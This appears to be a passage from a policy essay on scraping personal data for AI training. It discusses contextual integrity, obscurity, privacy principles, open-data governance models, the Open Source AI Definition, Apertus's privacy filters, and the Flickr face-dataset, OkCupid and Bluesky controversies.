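A defender of scraping can reply that the result of Nissenbaum's method depends on who chooses the setting. The release breaks the norms of a patients' forum, but it may break none if the setting is the open web, whose users have known for decades that search engines and archives copy their pages. The theory has no mechanical way to decide between these descriptions. In *The Great Scrape*, the law professors Daniel Solove and Woodrow Hartzog (2025) review research on people's expectations that supports the narrower one. They report that these expectations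 vary with the particular situation, including its rules, its design and the behaviour of others there, and that they affect how much people share. The designer would probably have written a different post if she had imagined a stranger keeping a copy of it.

### Practical obscurity

Before the web, most public records were hard to find, which protected people without any law. The US Supreme Court called this "practical obscurity" in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked for the FBI's criminal record sheet on a businessman, Charles Medico. The FBI compiled such sheets from court and police records across the country, and much of the information was already public somewhere. The Court still refused the request because it found a vast difference between records that someone could gather by searching courthouses one at a time and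 a computerised summary in a single place.

Facts about a person reveal more when combined. The designer's résumé gives her name and home address, and her forum post describes her epilepsy under a nickname. If she also uses that nickname on her portfolio site, a stranger who has all three pages can learn where a woman with epilepsy lives, which no single page reveals. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court reasoned similarly in its 1983 census ruling. An essay in Wieckmann's book cites that ruling for the conclusion that modern data processing leaves no "harmless" data.

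Hartzog and Fred Stutzman applied the idea to the internet in *The Case for Online Obscurity* (2013). They named four factors that make information easier to discover or understand: a search engine can find it, no password or other barrier protects it, it identifies the person, and a reader can make sense of it. Information is obscure if at least one of these is missing. The forum post is easy to find, but it is still obscure because it lacks a name. Obscurity is therefore a matter of degree, and a person can have some even on a public page.

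A training dataset is only partly comparable to the FBI's sheet. The FBI sorted its records by person, while a web archive stores pages in the order a crawler fetched them, so the designer's pages may lie billions of records apart. Search engines had also already removed much of her obscurity before anyone built the dataset. But anyone with the full files can search them for a nickname or a phone number as often as they like, without leaving a trace on the original sites, even after she has deleted the pages. Solove and Hartzog consider scraping a different act from letting people look at pages one by one, because it makes collecting and keeping information at scale so cheap.

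### Scraping and the privacy principles

Solove and Hartzog's main argument is that scraping personal data violates all eight of the Fair Information Practice Principles they examine. Privacy laws around the world draw on these principles. An early version dates from 1973, and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, expanded them in 1980 because governments feared what databases would make possible.

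Solove and Hartzog begin with fairness, which requires organisations to handle data as people would reasonably expect and without unjustified harm to them. Transparency requires organisations to tell people what they collect, and consent and individual control give people some say in it. Scrapers usually notify nobody. Many laws give the designer a right to demand deletion, but she cannot use it against a scraper she has never heard of. Solove and Hartzog allow that a general notice on the scraper's own website might satisfy some laws, but they think it would be useless in practice because people do not know whose website to check.

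The principles of purpose specification and data minimisation require much the same as their GDPR counterparts. Scrapers often collect data first and find uses for it later, and they keep it for as long as they like.

The last two principles mostly bind the websites. Onward transfer requires a company to vet any partner it gives personal data to and to impose conditions by contract. Data security requires it to keep unauthorised parties out. A scraper takes the same data with no vetting and no contract. Solove and Hartzog conclude that this creates two classes of recipient, because those that ask for the data accept duties that scrapers escape.

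Their claim is weaker for some principles than for others. A careful scraper can keep less personal data, as CommonPool's curators did with automatic filters. Breaches of the principles on purpose specification and onward transfer are harder to repair if the scraper then releases the data openly.

Solove and Hartzog also explain why courts have done little about this. Most American lawsuits over scraping are between companies and are decided under property, contract and computer-trespass law. hiQ scraped public LinkedIn profiles to sell employers analyses of their workers. A federal appeals court considered the privacy of LinkedIn's half a billion members only briefly, and was not convinced that any privacy interest they kept in their public profiles outweighed hiQ's interest in staying in business. Platforms are also unreliable defenders of their users' privacy. Meta once hired a company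 to scrape other sites and later sued it for scraping Meta. Licensing deals leave out the same people. OpenAI pays the picture agency Shutterstock for images, but the people in them receive nothing.

### Search engines, journalism and archives

An obvious objection is that the argument condemns too much: if scraping is wrong because it breaks the privacy principles, then search engines, journalists and archives are doing wrong too. Google crawls pages without asking the people named on them for consent. A journalist who scrapes a city's property records to expose a corrupt landlord does not notify the landlord first, and the Internet Archive keeps pages indefinitely for purposes that nobody can list in advance.

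Solove and Hartzog accept much of this. They write that a world without scraping "would hobble the internet", and they oppose a general ban because it would deprive researchers and journalists of tools for holding industry and government to account. They also worry that companies would use restrictions to block access to data the companies regard as their own. They still want the law to treat scraping personal data as a form of surveillance and to make websites guard against it. Scrapers would need a legitimate basis, and the law would encourage scraping in the public interest and restrict harmful or risky uses. Solove and Hartzog expect an "unpleasant compromise" for both sides.

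On search engines, they reply more specifically that most sites want visitors, so a search engine gives something back for what it copies, while a company that extracts data for its own use does not. This is convincing for the designer, who put her résumé online so that employers would find it, but not for her two former managers, who gain nothing when a search engine leads strangers to their phone numbers. It also does not explain why archives are acceptable, since an archive sends a site few visitors. The case for archives has to rest on the public interest, for instance in being able to prove that a newspaper has rewritten an article.

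If a search engine can break most of the principles and still be acceptable, breaking them doesn't by itself show that a scraper has done wrong. A scraper that breaks them must justify doing so, and whether the scraping is acceptable then depends on the public interest. Solove and Hartzog's approach is stricter than the slogan "information wants to be free" because it puts the burden of justification on whoever copies the data. A linguist or an auditor may be able to meet that burden. The curator of an open dataset would find it harder, because relying on the public interest would require knowing who the recipients are and having some control over what they do.

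## The case for sharing under conditions

Supporters of a third position want curators to have that knowledge and control. They think data, including some personal data, should circulate, but under rules that a community or public body sets. Many are veterans of the open movement who came to think that an open licence protects too little.

### The Paradox of Open

*The Paradox of Open* (Keller and Tarkowski, 2021) is the best-known statement of this change of mind. Keller and Tarkowski had campaigned for open access to knowledge for almost twenty years, and they wrote the essay to launch their think tank, Open Future. The movement's first opponents were publishers and entertainment companies, which made money by controlling access to information. A few large platforms then displaced those companies, and openness does little to weaken platforms. Open licences make it easier for anyone to use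 information for any purpose, so Keller and Tarkowski expect most of the benefit to go to "those with the best means to make use of them". The paradox in the title is that openness both challenges concentrated power and helps create it.

They also admit that advocates of openness, themselves included, had largely ignored how permissive sharing can harm others. They want "open" to mean managing how information is used so that the public benefits and people keep their privacy.

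In *Misunderestimating openness*, Boyle replied that critics of openness were asking the wrong question. Boyle is a law professor who sat on the founding board of Creative Commons, the organisation behind the best-known open licences. He grants that powerful companies gain from open resources, but asks whether they would gain even more if all information were proprietary. He compares openness to free speech and democracy, which people cannot have if they permit only the results they like. He would use competition law and better privacy regulation to deal with the platforms, and leave the open movement to do what it is good at.

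Boyle's comparison is a good answer on competition but a weak one on privacy, which he calls a red herring. He asks what privacy harm could follow when copyright owners choose to share their own work. The graphic designer can choose to share her drawings, but she can't make that choice for the two former managers on her résumé. Boyle is right that property rules, open or closed, make poor privacy tools, and this is a reason to add other rules to the licence.

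The economist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that share fisheries, forests and pastures. *Gatekeepers of open* (Zygmuntowski, 2023) draws on her work to argue that Boyle overlooks an option between open and closed. Communities can keep a shared resource relatively open if they set boundaries, monitor its use and punish misuse. Zygmuntowski argues that privacy can be used up, because a person whose data leaks has lost it. This responds to the obvious objection that copying a file leaves the original intact, while catching a fish leaves one fewer for everyone else.

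### The AI_Commons recommendations

Open Future worked out what such rules might look like in a project about openly licensed Flickr photographs that researchers had used to train face recognition. In *AI_Commons*, Tarkowski and Warso (2023) found a "governance vacuum". The photographers, Flickr, the people who wrote the licence and the dataset's builders had all made decisions that led to this use, but none had taken responsibility for the people in the pictures. When someone at a workshop in San Francisco asked who was at fault, the answer was that everyone was.

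Tarkowski and Warso treat copyright as a floor on which to build further rules. Creative Commons' *Should CC-Licensed Content be Used to Train AI?* had already acknowledged in 2021 that its licences do not cover privacy and that openness is not an end in itself. The AI_Commons report calls a resource with only a licence an "open access commons". For training data it recommends a stronger commons, with more specific rules on access and use and some means of enforcing them. Its more concrete proposals are these:

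- Licence organisations and photo-sharing sites should give people clearer guidance about privacy before they publish pictures of others.
- People who share their work should have finer control over its uses, and perhaps tools to trace where it goes.
- Researchers and regulators should explore ways to retract harmful datasets that are already in circulation.
- Building well-governed new datasets should take priority over policing the old ones.

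The second proposal helps the person who uploaded a photograph more than the people in it. Tarkowski and Warso concede that the assumption that a photographer had permission from the people pictured is often a legal fiction, and that there is no way to pass individual consent on to later users at scale. They also expect opt-outs to have a limited effect once copies of a dataset have spread.

*Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2024) sets out six principles. The first is to share as much as possible while keeping necessary restrictions. The others call for documentation, respect for the choices of data subjects and creators, a fair return to those who maintain the data, good data quality, and trusted institutions in which the community has a say.

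These principles do not require restricting access to all personal data. Mozilla's Common Voice openly publishes voice recordings. Volunteers gave it almost 4,000 hours of speech in Kinyarwanda, Kiswahili and Luganda so that developers could build speech technology for those languages. The medical database UK Biobank also holds data from volunteers, but it allows access only for research because health data is much more sensitive. In both cases the volunteers knew they were contributing to a dataset, unlike people whose data was scraped from the web.

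### "As open as possible, as closed as necessary"

Under the European research policy norm "as open as possible, as closed as necessary", researchers should publish their data by default and withhold only as much as a reason such as privacy, security or commercial confidentiality requires. If one column of a table identifies patients, the researchers can remove it and publish the rest.

The norm usually accompanies the FAIR principles, under which data should be findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable. Accessible data can still be restricted under FAIR. A hospital can require an application for a dataset and still follow the principles if it publishes a description of the data and the conditions for access. The norm's weakness is that it does not specify who decides which restrictions are "necessary" or how large a privacy risk justifies them.

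The EU wrote the norm into its Open Data Directive of 2019, in the article on publicly funded research data. The directive's main purpose is to let people and companies reuse documents that public bodies hold, including for profit. It leaves the GDPR fully in force and excludes two kinds of material to protect personal data. The first is documents that access rules already close on data-protection grounds. The second is parts of accessible documents that contain personal data, if the law defines their reuse as incompatible with data protection or as harmful to privacy. Under the second exception, anyone may be able to read a page of a public register without having a right under the directive to reuse the names on it. The directive binds public bodies and does not regulate scrapers, but it clearly distinguishes access to personal data from the right to reuse it.

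Indigenous organisations found that FAIR left something out. FAIR helps the people who want to reuse data, and has little to offer a community that outsiders have studied for generations without giving much back. The Global Indigenous Data Alliance therefore adopted the CARE principles to complement it, as Tarkowski and Warso describe. The letters stand for:

- collective benefit, so that the people whom the data describes gain from its use;
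- authority to control, which means that Indigenous peoples govern data about themselves, their lands and their knowledge;
- responsibility, which obliges those who use the data to show how it supports these peoples;
- ethics, which puts the rights and welfare of Indigenous peoples first at every stage.

The CARE principles protect a group, which neither an ordinary licence nor individual consent can do. Researchers can remove every name from a genetic study and still publish a conclusion about a whole people that its members consider harmful. The New Zealand broadcaster that keeps its te reo Māori recordings under a community licence follows the same idea. CARE is much harder to apply to a scrape of billions of pages, because the curators may not know which communities' data it contains. Even for a small archive, someone has to decide who speaks for the community and what happens when a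 member disagrees.

### The Open Source AI Definition

The Open Source Initiative (OSI), the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, had to decide whether a model can be open if its training data is not. A program is open source only if its publisher provides the source code, the form in which a programmer would prefer to modify it. A trained model has no exact equivalent of source code. In October 2024, after more than two years of work, the OSI released version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition.

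The Open Source Initiative requires developers to release the model's parameters, including its weights, and the complete code for processing the data and for training and running the model. For the data, they must provide "data information" detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. They must describe all the training data, including where it came from and how they selected, labelled and filtered it, and list where others can get any of it that is publicly available or for sale.

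The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* distinguish four classes of training data:

| Class | What the developer must do |
|---|---|
| Open: anyone may copy, change and reshare it | Share it |
| Public: anyone can inspect it for as long as it stays available | Give full details of where to get it |
| Obtainable: others can get it, possibly for a fee | Give full details of where to get it |
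| Unshareable: the developer has an explainable reason not to share it, such as personal information | Describe it in detail |

The Open Source Initiative (OSI) created the last class mainly with medicine in mind. Its *Report from OSS EU 2025 and AI_dev* (2025) explains that patients may agree to let a hospital train a diagnostic model on their records but not to publish them. If the definition required the release of all training data, no such model could be open source unless the hospital published the records. Under the actual definition, a second hospital can read the description, assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients' records and train its own version.

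The designer's résumé fits two classes. It is public, so the developer should tell everyone where to find it, but it is also personal information, which the developer need only describe. The definition does not specify which class takes priority or address whether the developer should have had the data. The language model Pythia, which OSI volunteers judged compliant, was trained on The Pile, one of the datasets in which auditors have documented personal information.

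Many open-source developers object that a system without its data is not open. The Free Software Foundation, quoted by FOSS Force, will not call a machine-learning application free unless users have the same freedoms over all its training data as over its code. Users who cannot inspect the data also have to trust the developer's description of it. In the OSI forum discussion *The OSAID requires training data to be shared*, a critic called the category of unshareable data a loophole that lets the builders of opaque systems escape scrutiny. In Open Future's *The Open Source AI Definition is a step forward in defining openness* (2024), Keller and Tarkowski call the OSI's choice pragmatic, but they consider training data the closest thing a model has to source code and would have kept the name "open source" for systems whose data is open too.

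The Open Source Initiative (OSI) replies that developers do not necessarily need the original data to modify a trained model. Volunteers who examined existing systems for the OSI rated the training and data-processing code as more important for this. The OSI also argues that so little data is fully open that a stricter rule would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche, while proprietary developers would keep training on everything else. Users who distrust the unshareable data can retrain the model without it.

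A description of the dataset is reasonable for someone who wants to adapt a model, but it doesn't serve an auditor well, because developers cannot describe what they have not noticed. Hong and colleagues found the résumés in CommonPool by looking at the images, and a description could not have replaced that inspection.

The two organisations are closer on medical records than their argument suggests. The Free Software Foundation accepts that a developer may have valid moral reasons to withhold them. It would still call the resulting system nonfree, but it says using the system could be "ethically excusable". The two organisations would probably give a hospital the same advice but disagree about the label. The label matters in law because the EU's AI Act exempts open-source AI from some duties. The Linux Foundation avoids the problem with a three-tier framework, in which data sharing is one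 of the main differences between tiers, whereas the OSI wanted a single threshold.

The OSI has promised to develop the definition further, but in August 2026 its website still carried version 1.0. Early critics of the definition were still unconvinced a year after its release. Bruce Perens, who wrote the original definition of open-source software, told FOSS Force (2025) that companies were still calling models open source when they were not, a practice the new definition was supposed to discourage. Amanda Brock, who heads the advocacy group OpenUK, preferred to define openness separately for software, data and models. That would at least let a developer label its code as open while stating that the patients' records are closed.

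### Applications, agreements, secure rooms and trusts

Developers and public bodies already have several ways to share data without publishing it. The simplest is to require people to request access. Hugging Face offers this option to anyone who uploads a dataset, and the Allen Institute for AI has used it for Dolma, a large collection of text. Requiring a request discourages casual misuse, but uploaders can choose to approve every request automatically, in which case the system only records names, which applicants may have invented.

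A use agreement adds duties that continue after the download. Recipients typically promise to use the data only for a stated purpose, not to identify anyone in it, not to pass it on and to delete it at the end. A curator can therefore give files to a linguist and refuse the same files to a face-recognition company, which an open licence doesn't allow. The agreement binds only those who sign it, though, and the people in the data are usually not parties to it. The publisher also has to discover a breach before acting on it.

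Some developers put similar conditions into a public licence. "Responsible AI" licences let anyone take a model or dataset but forbid certain harmful uses, such as some kinds of surveillance. They do not meet the OSI's definition, which requires freedom to use a system for any purpose. The more practical problem for privacy is that a licence is unlikely to deter a stalker who downloads a list of home addresses.

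Secure rooms give stronger protection because the data never leaves them. Most are now computer systems that researchers reach remotely. In Finland, researchers apply to a public authority, Findata, for a permit to reuse health data, then work in a secure environment called Kapseli. Typically, researchers in such a system can run calculations on the records but cannot download them, and staff check the results before release. The HathiTrust library uses a related method that lets scholars analyse digitised books by computer without getting copies to read.

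Analysing data in a secure room works well for statistics but much less well for training AI models. Training a large model takes more computing power than most secure rooms have. An employee can check a table of averages for rows that describe a single patient, but nobody can tell whether a model has memorised a patient's record by reading its billions of weights. Developers can lower the risk with differential privacy, which adds calibrated noise during training, or with synthetic records, though both can make the model less accurate. Outsiders who want to check the work also need access to the secure room.

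In a data trust, trustees manage the data and owe a duty to the people it describes, so they can negotiate conditions, refuse a request or demand something in return. In a data cooperative, those people are members and vote. *Data Governance in Open Source AI* (Tarkowski, 2025), written with the OSI, recommends both for data that its holders cannot share openly. Trustees have time to read applications that no patient would read, and they can bargain for thousands of people at once. But a trust controls only the data that people bring to it. A scraper can copy the designer's résumé from her website without dealing with her trustees.

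There is also little experience to build on, and The GovLab's *Why Responsible Data Access will determine the Future of AI* notes that researchers have produced limited guidance on how to set up a data commons. Political opposition has been another obstacle. In Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023), Keller and Tarkowski describe trying to get public access to privately held data into the EU's Data Act. The right opposed it as interference with private property, and the left on data-protection grounds.

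### Apertus, an attempt at openness and compliance

Two Swiss technical universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, released the Apertus family of language models in September 2025 with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre. The team wanted to comply with Swiss and European law and still publish everything others would need to rebuild the models. They restricted what went into the models rather than who could have them. They released the weights and training code, along with scripts that reassemble most of the data from public sources.

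The first restriction concerned opt-outs. An old crawl contains many pages whose owners have since disallowed AI crawlers. The Apertus team applied robots.txt files from January 2025 to crawls going back to 2013. If a site now blocked AI crawlers, they removed its pages from all the earlier years. They estimated that this removed about 8% of their English text and 4% of the text in other languages.

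This is a real concession to site owners, and it shows that a developer can respect a refusal that came late. But it follows the wishes of the site's owner, not those of the people whose data is on the site. If the designer put her résumé on her own site and never wrote a robots.txt file, the page stays in the dataset. If a recruitment site copied the résumé, that site's owner makes the decision.

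Next, the team searched the web text for personal data with a recognisable pattern, such as email addresses, IP addresses and bank account numbers, and replaced each with a neutral marker. Home addresses are harder to find this way, and no simple pattern can identify a sentence about someone's epilepsy. The filter would remove the designer's email address but leave her name and work history.

The third measure was meant to limit memorisation. A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, and training corrects it when it is wrong. Apertus used a method called the "goldfish loss", which skips the correction for about one token in 50. The preceding 50 tokens determine whether a token is skipped, so the same tokens are skipped every time a passage appears, and the model never learns them from that passage. If it later begins to reproduce the text, it has to guess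 each skipped token, and a wrong guess usually leads it away from the original.

To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the training data, some of them 128 times. The models, when prompted with the beginning of a passage, reproduced hardly more of the rest than they did for text that was not in the training data. The method worked less well for near-duplicates. If two copies differ slightly in spelling or layout, the gaps fall in different places, and the model can learn from one copy what it missed in the other.

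The method also protects long passages much better than short facts. If training skips each token with a probability of 2%, a 200-token passage has about a 98% chance of containing at least one skipped token, compared with about 18% for a ten-token phone number. The goldfish loss is therefore better suited to stopping a model from reproducing a newspaper article than to hiding the phone numbers of the designer's managers. However, a model is unlikely to memorise a number that it saw only once.

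Apertus performed about as well as other fully open models of its time, so these precautions did not severely harm its performance. They protect personal data mainly in Apertus itself, because anyone can still download the public web datasets the Swiss team used, without the opt-outs and filters it added. The team also asks users to download a new filter every six months that blocks the model from outputting personal data people have asked to have deleted, but it cannot make users do this.

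### Who decides on access

The main objection to sharing under conditions is that whoever decides who gets the data may prefer researchers who cause no trouble. In August 2021, for example, Facebook shut the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political advertisements on its site with the help of volunteers. Facebook said it was protecting users' privacy and complying with an order from the US Federal Trade Commission. The commission publicly replied that the order did not prevent research of this kind.

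Zygmuntowski grants that gatekeepers may be biased, captured or slow, but replies that politics shapes access to data in any case. This reply is inadequate, because nobody can turn a critic away from a dataset that anyone can download. His proposal is stronger, because it would take decisions about requests for health data away from companies with something to hide. Democratic institutions would review the requests and make sure that the gains are shared fairly.

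The EU has tried a version of this under its Digital Services Act. National regulators decide which researchers may see certain data held by the largest platforms, and the platforms can ask for changes only on limited grounds. A regulator can publish its criteria and give reasons for a refusal, which makes favouritism easier to spot. But applicants must belong to a research organisation, so Mario Zechner, the programmer who compared Austrian supermarket prices on his own initiative, would probably not have qualified. A system for researchers also doesn't help the designer find out whether her résumé is in a dataset. A public gatekeeper could search the files for her name without releasing them, but it would have to offer this as a separate service.

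The strength of the objection depends on what would happen without a permit system. A hospital would otherwise keep its records to itself, so a permit system gives researchers access they would not have had. Data from the open web would often be free to download instead, and a refusal then hinders a university auditor far more than a large company with its own crawler.

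## Does making something public permit its use for training?

Anyone can copy an open web page without asking, and people who release scraped data often argue that whoever put the page online has already given permission. A dispute over photographs on Flickr, a photo-sharing site, tested this argument in circumstances that favoured it, because the photographers had also chosen licences that let strangers reuse their pictures.

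### From Flickr to face recognition

In 2002, Creative Commons released licences that let creators permit reuse of their work in advance, on conditions such as credit or no commercial use. Flickr, which opened in 2004, adopted them early. In 2014 its owner, Yahoo, released YFCC100M, a list of 99.2 million photos and 0.8 million videos that Flickr users had published under these licences. Each entry links to the item and includes its user, licence, title and tags. Nearly half the entries also include a location.

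Thomee, Elizalde and colleagues (2015), in *YFCC100M*, presented the list as a careful alternative to the common practice of harvesting pictures as "academic fair use" without checking the photographers' terms. They wanted all researchers to have the same data, and called the collection "free and legal to use". They took more care over copyright than most. Their discussion of rights does not mention the people in the pictures, although their software detected people in about 11.3 million of the photos.

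Researchers at the University of Washington used the list in 2015 to build MegaFace, a dataset for testing and training face recognition. Earlier datasets had relied on celebrities, who are too few to supply a million different faces. *The MegaFace Benchmark* (2015) notes that Yahoo's photographs are under Creative Commons licences "and hence can be released for research". *MegaFace* (2021), by Adam Harvey, an artist who tracks face datasets, reports that the collection grew to 3.3 million photographs of about 672,000 people. Many were children, whom face recognition handled badly.

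*How Photos of Your Kids Are Powering Surveillance Technology*, a 2019 investigation by The New York Times, describes two safeguards that failed. Yahoo had published links instead of images so that people could remove a photo from the dataset by deleting it, but the MegaFace team downloaded the images and redistributed them. The university that distributed MegaFace asked recipients to agree to use it only for noncommercial research and education, but it approved the newspaper's request within a minute. More than 300 research groups worked with MegaFace before the university stopped distributing it in 2020.

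IBM used the same list to build Diversity in Faces, a dataset describing about 970,000 faces, which it released in January 2019. *Diversity in Faces* (Merler, Ratha and colleagues, 2019) was meant to make face recognition fairer. The faces in one popular older dataset were 77% male and 81% lighter-skinned. The team chose Flickr photos partly because many had Creative Commons licences. They described each face in ten ways, including the distances between its features, its symmetry, its skin colour and the person's estimated age. The photographers had published none of these measurements, so IBM was creating new information about people from pictures others had shared.

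### "Licensed, not scraped"

Most of the photographers learned of IBM's project, if at all, from an NBC News report in March 2019. In that report, *Facial recognition's 'dirty little secret'*, Solon (2019) wrote that researchers were sweeping up photos by the millions without the knowledge of the people who posted them. HealthBlawg's *IBM's Facial Recognition Database* (2019), a lawyer's blog post, called the coverage hyperbole and said the photos were licensed, not scraped. Both were right, since a licence can be valid even if the person who chose it did not foresee a particular use.

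IBM used a picture that Jessamyn West, a librarian in Vermont, took of a friend's family eating ice cream. She would have felt differently if someone had asked her first, according to CBS News' *If Your Image Is Online, It Might Be Training Facial-Recognition AI*. In Axios' *IBM trained facial recognition using Flickr images* (2019), she objected that people were taking permission given in one context and using it for something entirely different, an argument close to the theory of contextual integrity. IBM answered that only verified researchers had access and that photographers and subjects could opt out, but it offered no way to search the dataset. NBC built a tool that searched it by Flickr username, which was little help to people in someone else's pictures.

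People in photos that someone else uploaded had the least say. Chloe Papa was 19 when The New York Times told them that MegaFace contained childhood pictures their mother had posted in 2005. They said they had learned in high school biology that researchers ask people before studying them. A 15-year-old in Las Vegas, who avoided posting photos of himself, was in the dataset because his uncle had uploaded pictures of a family reunion. Some users were indifferent. Chris Scheufele, a web developer in Illinois, said that anyone who makes information public "should expect it to be scraped". When the reporters asked about the people in his photos, he said he hadn't talked to his wife about it.

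### The lawsuits

Most Americans in these datasets had no legal claim. Illinois residents were an exception because a 2008 state law bars private companies from collecting scans of a person's face geometry without consent. The law allows damages of $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company was reckless. Starting in 2020, Illinois residents sued five companies over Diversity in Faces.

| Defendant | Outcome |
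|---|---|
| IBM | A judge let most of the claims proceed in 2020, and the parties later agreed to end the case |
| FaceFirst | The parties agreed to end the case |
| Microsoft and Amazon | Both companies won without a trial in October 2022 |
| Google | A judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, the plaintiffs amended it, and the parties settled in October 2025 on undisclosed terms |

IBM argued that the Illinois law excludes photographs, but the judge found this unpersuasive, according to Biometric Update's *Six of eight claims in IBM biometric data privacy suit upheld*. Microsoft and Amazon won on narrower grounds. Inside Privacy's *What the Diversity in Faces Litigation Means for Biometric Technologies* explains that the relevant events had not happened mainly in Illinois and that neither company had used the dataset to improve its products. Google later settled, as Biometric Update's *Google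 settles biometric data privacy lawsuit over attempts to weed out bias* reports, and the settlement left the merits undecided.

None of these outcomes depended on whether a Creative Commons licence or posting a photo amounts to permission. The University of Washington also avoided that question over MegaFace by saying that the Illinois law applies to private entities, not to a public university.

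### Why the licence did not settle it

Photographers can license only the rights they hold. Version 4.0 of the Creative Commons licences excludes "publicity, privacy, and/or other similar personality rights", though licensors waive their own such rights as far as reuse requires. West's waiver could therefore cover her self-portrait, which IBM also used, but not the picture of her friend's daughters. Many Flickr photos carry an older version of the licence, which is also a copyright licence.

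The licence may not even protect the photographer. Its conditions apply only where copyright law requires permission, and American law allows some copying without permission as fair use. Nick Alt, whose pictures of children at a public event were in MegaFace, had joined Flickr because it let him forbid commercial use. He told The New York Times that he would never have agreed to the use of his pictures for machine learning. By Harvey's count, 69% of the photographs in MegaFace had a licence that barred commercial use. Commercial use of these photos was a violation only if the companies needed a licence, though Harvey treats it as a mass violation.

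All the licences on MegaFace's photos required credit to the photographer, but such credit can help to identify the person in the picture. Harvey (2022), in *Creative Commons and the Face Recognition Problem*, calls this a Catch-22. The university said it had kept a number with each photo that led back to the photographer's account, in order to honour the licences. Harvey does not regard this as proper credit, but the New York Times still used the numbers to trace photographers and, through them, find some of the children.

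Open licences also made these faces easier to collect. Harvey points out in HOLO's *Creative Commons Licenses Feed Biometric Datasets, Adam Harvey Warns* (2023) that ordinary copyright does not stop biometric use but does prohibit redistributing the image file, which Creative Commons licences allow. He estimates that only about 2% of the photos on Flickr carried such a licence in 2022. Photographers who chose these licences therefore exposed their friends and families more than those who kept all their rights.

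### Creative Commons changes course

Creative Commons responded the day after NBC's story with a statement, *Use and Fair Use*. It said that it had designed its licences to ease copyright restrictions, and that copyright "is not a good tool to protect individual privacy". It wanted lawmakers and the public to address surveillance and research ethics. The statement was legally sound, but it offered no remedy to the people in the photographs.

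Open licensing also depends on what Tarkowski and Warso call "permission given in advance". This means nobody has to ask, but it requires people to accept uses they cannot foresee. A parent posting Halloween pictures in 2005 could hardly have weighed the risks of face recognition in 2019. Tarkowski and Warso surveyed people who share openly licensed photos and found that they were unsure who should be responsible for how the faces in those photos are used.

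In June 2025, Creative Commons launched CC signals, a set of preferences that creators could express to AI developers. *Introducing CC Signals* describes the aim as more reciprocity between the two groups. After consultation, Creative Commons did not keep the idea in its original form. Its *Update on CC Signals* (2026) reports that its community consistently objected that preferences without enforcement do not shift power. Creative Commons acknowledges there that people often read its licences as permission to train, and that this reading follows from the licences' design. It decided against adding AI restrictions to the licences, partly because they deliberately cover only copyright and related rights. Some in the open movement would also consider any control beyond copyright a betrayal, while others consider it essential.

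Creative Commons' *From Signals to Infrastructure* (2026) sets out three lines of work:

- AI developers would have to credit their sources where this is technically possible, for instance in systems that look up specific documents before answering.
- Creators could opt out of AI uses, with exceptions for purposes such as preservation and nonprofit research.
- Libraries, archives and similar institutions could set legally enforceable terms for the bulk use of their collections.

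Creative Commons planned to begin pilots within the year. The third proposal moves from free release toward sharing under conditions. All three proposals mainly give power to creators and to institutions that hold collections. People in a photograph would still depend on the photographer or the archive to consider them, and stronger credit could make some of them easier to find.

### Dating profiles and social media posts

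The Flickr photographers had at least chosen to let others reuse their work. In two other cases, the defence was that the data was already accessible.

In May 2016, the Danish graduate student Emil Kirkegaard and his collaborators published data on nearly 70,000 users of the dating site OkCupid, including usernames, ages, locations, sexual orientations and answers to intimate questions. They collected the data with a scraper and posted it on the Open Science Framework, where researchers share their work. They meant it for social science, not for AI, but anyone could download it. When someone asked Kirkegaard on Twitter whether he had anonymised the data, he replied, "No. Data is already public." According to the draft paper, the release merely presented the data in a more useful form.

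That added usefulness is the main objection to the release. OkCupid's members answered the questions so the site could match them, and other people normally saw the answers one profile at a time. With the file, a stranger could sort everyone in it by town and sexual orientation. OkCupid filed a copyright complaint, and the Open Science Framework took the data down within days. The outcome again depended on copyright law, which this time favoured removal, although the members' interest was in their privacy.

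Bluesky is a social network that streams all its public posts to anyone who connects to an open feed. In November 2024, Daniel van Strien, who worked at Hugging Face, used the feed to assemble a dataset of one million posts for machine-learning research and put it on the company's site. The dataset included identifiers that could be traced to the people who wrote the posts. Many users were angry, though defenders pointed out that Bluesky was built so that outsiders could read and reuse posts. Van Strien soon removed the data and apologised, saying he had violated principles of transparency and consent. Within days, other people uploaded larger collections of posts.

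Bluesky's posts were more clearly public than OkCupid's profiles, and most were far less sensitive. Users still objected, because they did not think that letting anyone read their posts meant agreeing to have them collected. In the CBS News report, David Shamma, who helped build YFCC100M, similarly thought that people expect others to use their photographs but are surprised to learn exactly what for. Bluesky said it could not enforce its users' wishes outside its own systems, and compared itself to a website whose robots.txt file crawlers may ignore.

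### "Publicly available" in American law

Unlike the GDPR, the privacy laws of California and Oregon exempt much publicly available information. California's main exemptions cover information lawfully available in government records and information that a business reasonably believes the person, or widely distributed media, lawfully made available to the general public. They also cover information passed on by someone to whom the person disclosed it, unless the person restricted it to a specific audience. Oregon has no equivalent of this last exemption, but it does exempt government records, information in widely distributed media, and information that a company reasonably understands the person to have lawfully made public.

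The graphic designer put her own résumé on an open website, so both exemptions probably cover what it says about her. It is less clear whether they cover the phone numbers of her two former managers, who gave them to her and did not publish them themselves. In California, the numbers may be exempt unless the managers had restricted them to a specific audience, such as prospective employers. In Oregon, a developer would have to argue either that the managers had made the numbers public themselves or that a small personal site counts as widely distributed media, and neither argument is strong.

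The exemptions have other limits. California does not treat biometric information as public if a business collected it without the person's knowledge, so the law could protect a scan of a face even where the photograph is exempt. Both laws also require that the information became public lawfully. Hong and colleagues describe a person who found their own leaked medical records through LAION-5B, a predecessor of CommonPool. The records were not lawfully public, even though anyone could reach them. One of LAION-5B's creators responded that the website hosting the images was responsible.

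Anyone who scrapes billions of items can rarely tell a leaked record from a published one, or a résumé that its owner posted from one that a stranger copied, and so probably cannot reasonably believe that every item is public in the legal sense. But the California law mostly binds businesses above a certain size, so it may not apply to a university team that releases such a dataset. Hong and colleagues want lawmakers to rethink what counts as publicly available information so that it no longer protects indiscriminate scraping for AI.

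### Refusal by robots.txt

Some developers treat a page as available unless the site's robots.txt file tells crawlers to stay away. This is easy to automate, but it gives the decision to whoever runs the website. The designer can write such a file for her own site but not for the patients' forum or Pinterest, and her former managers have no say over the file on her site.

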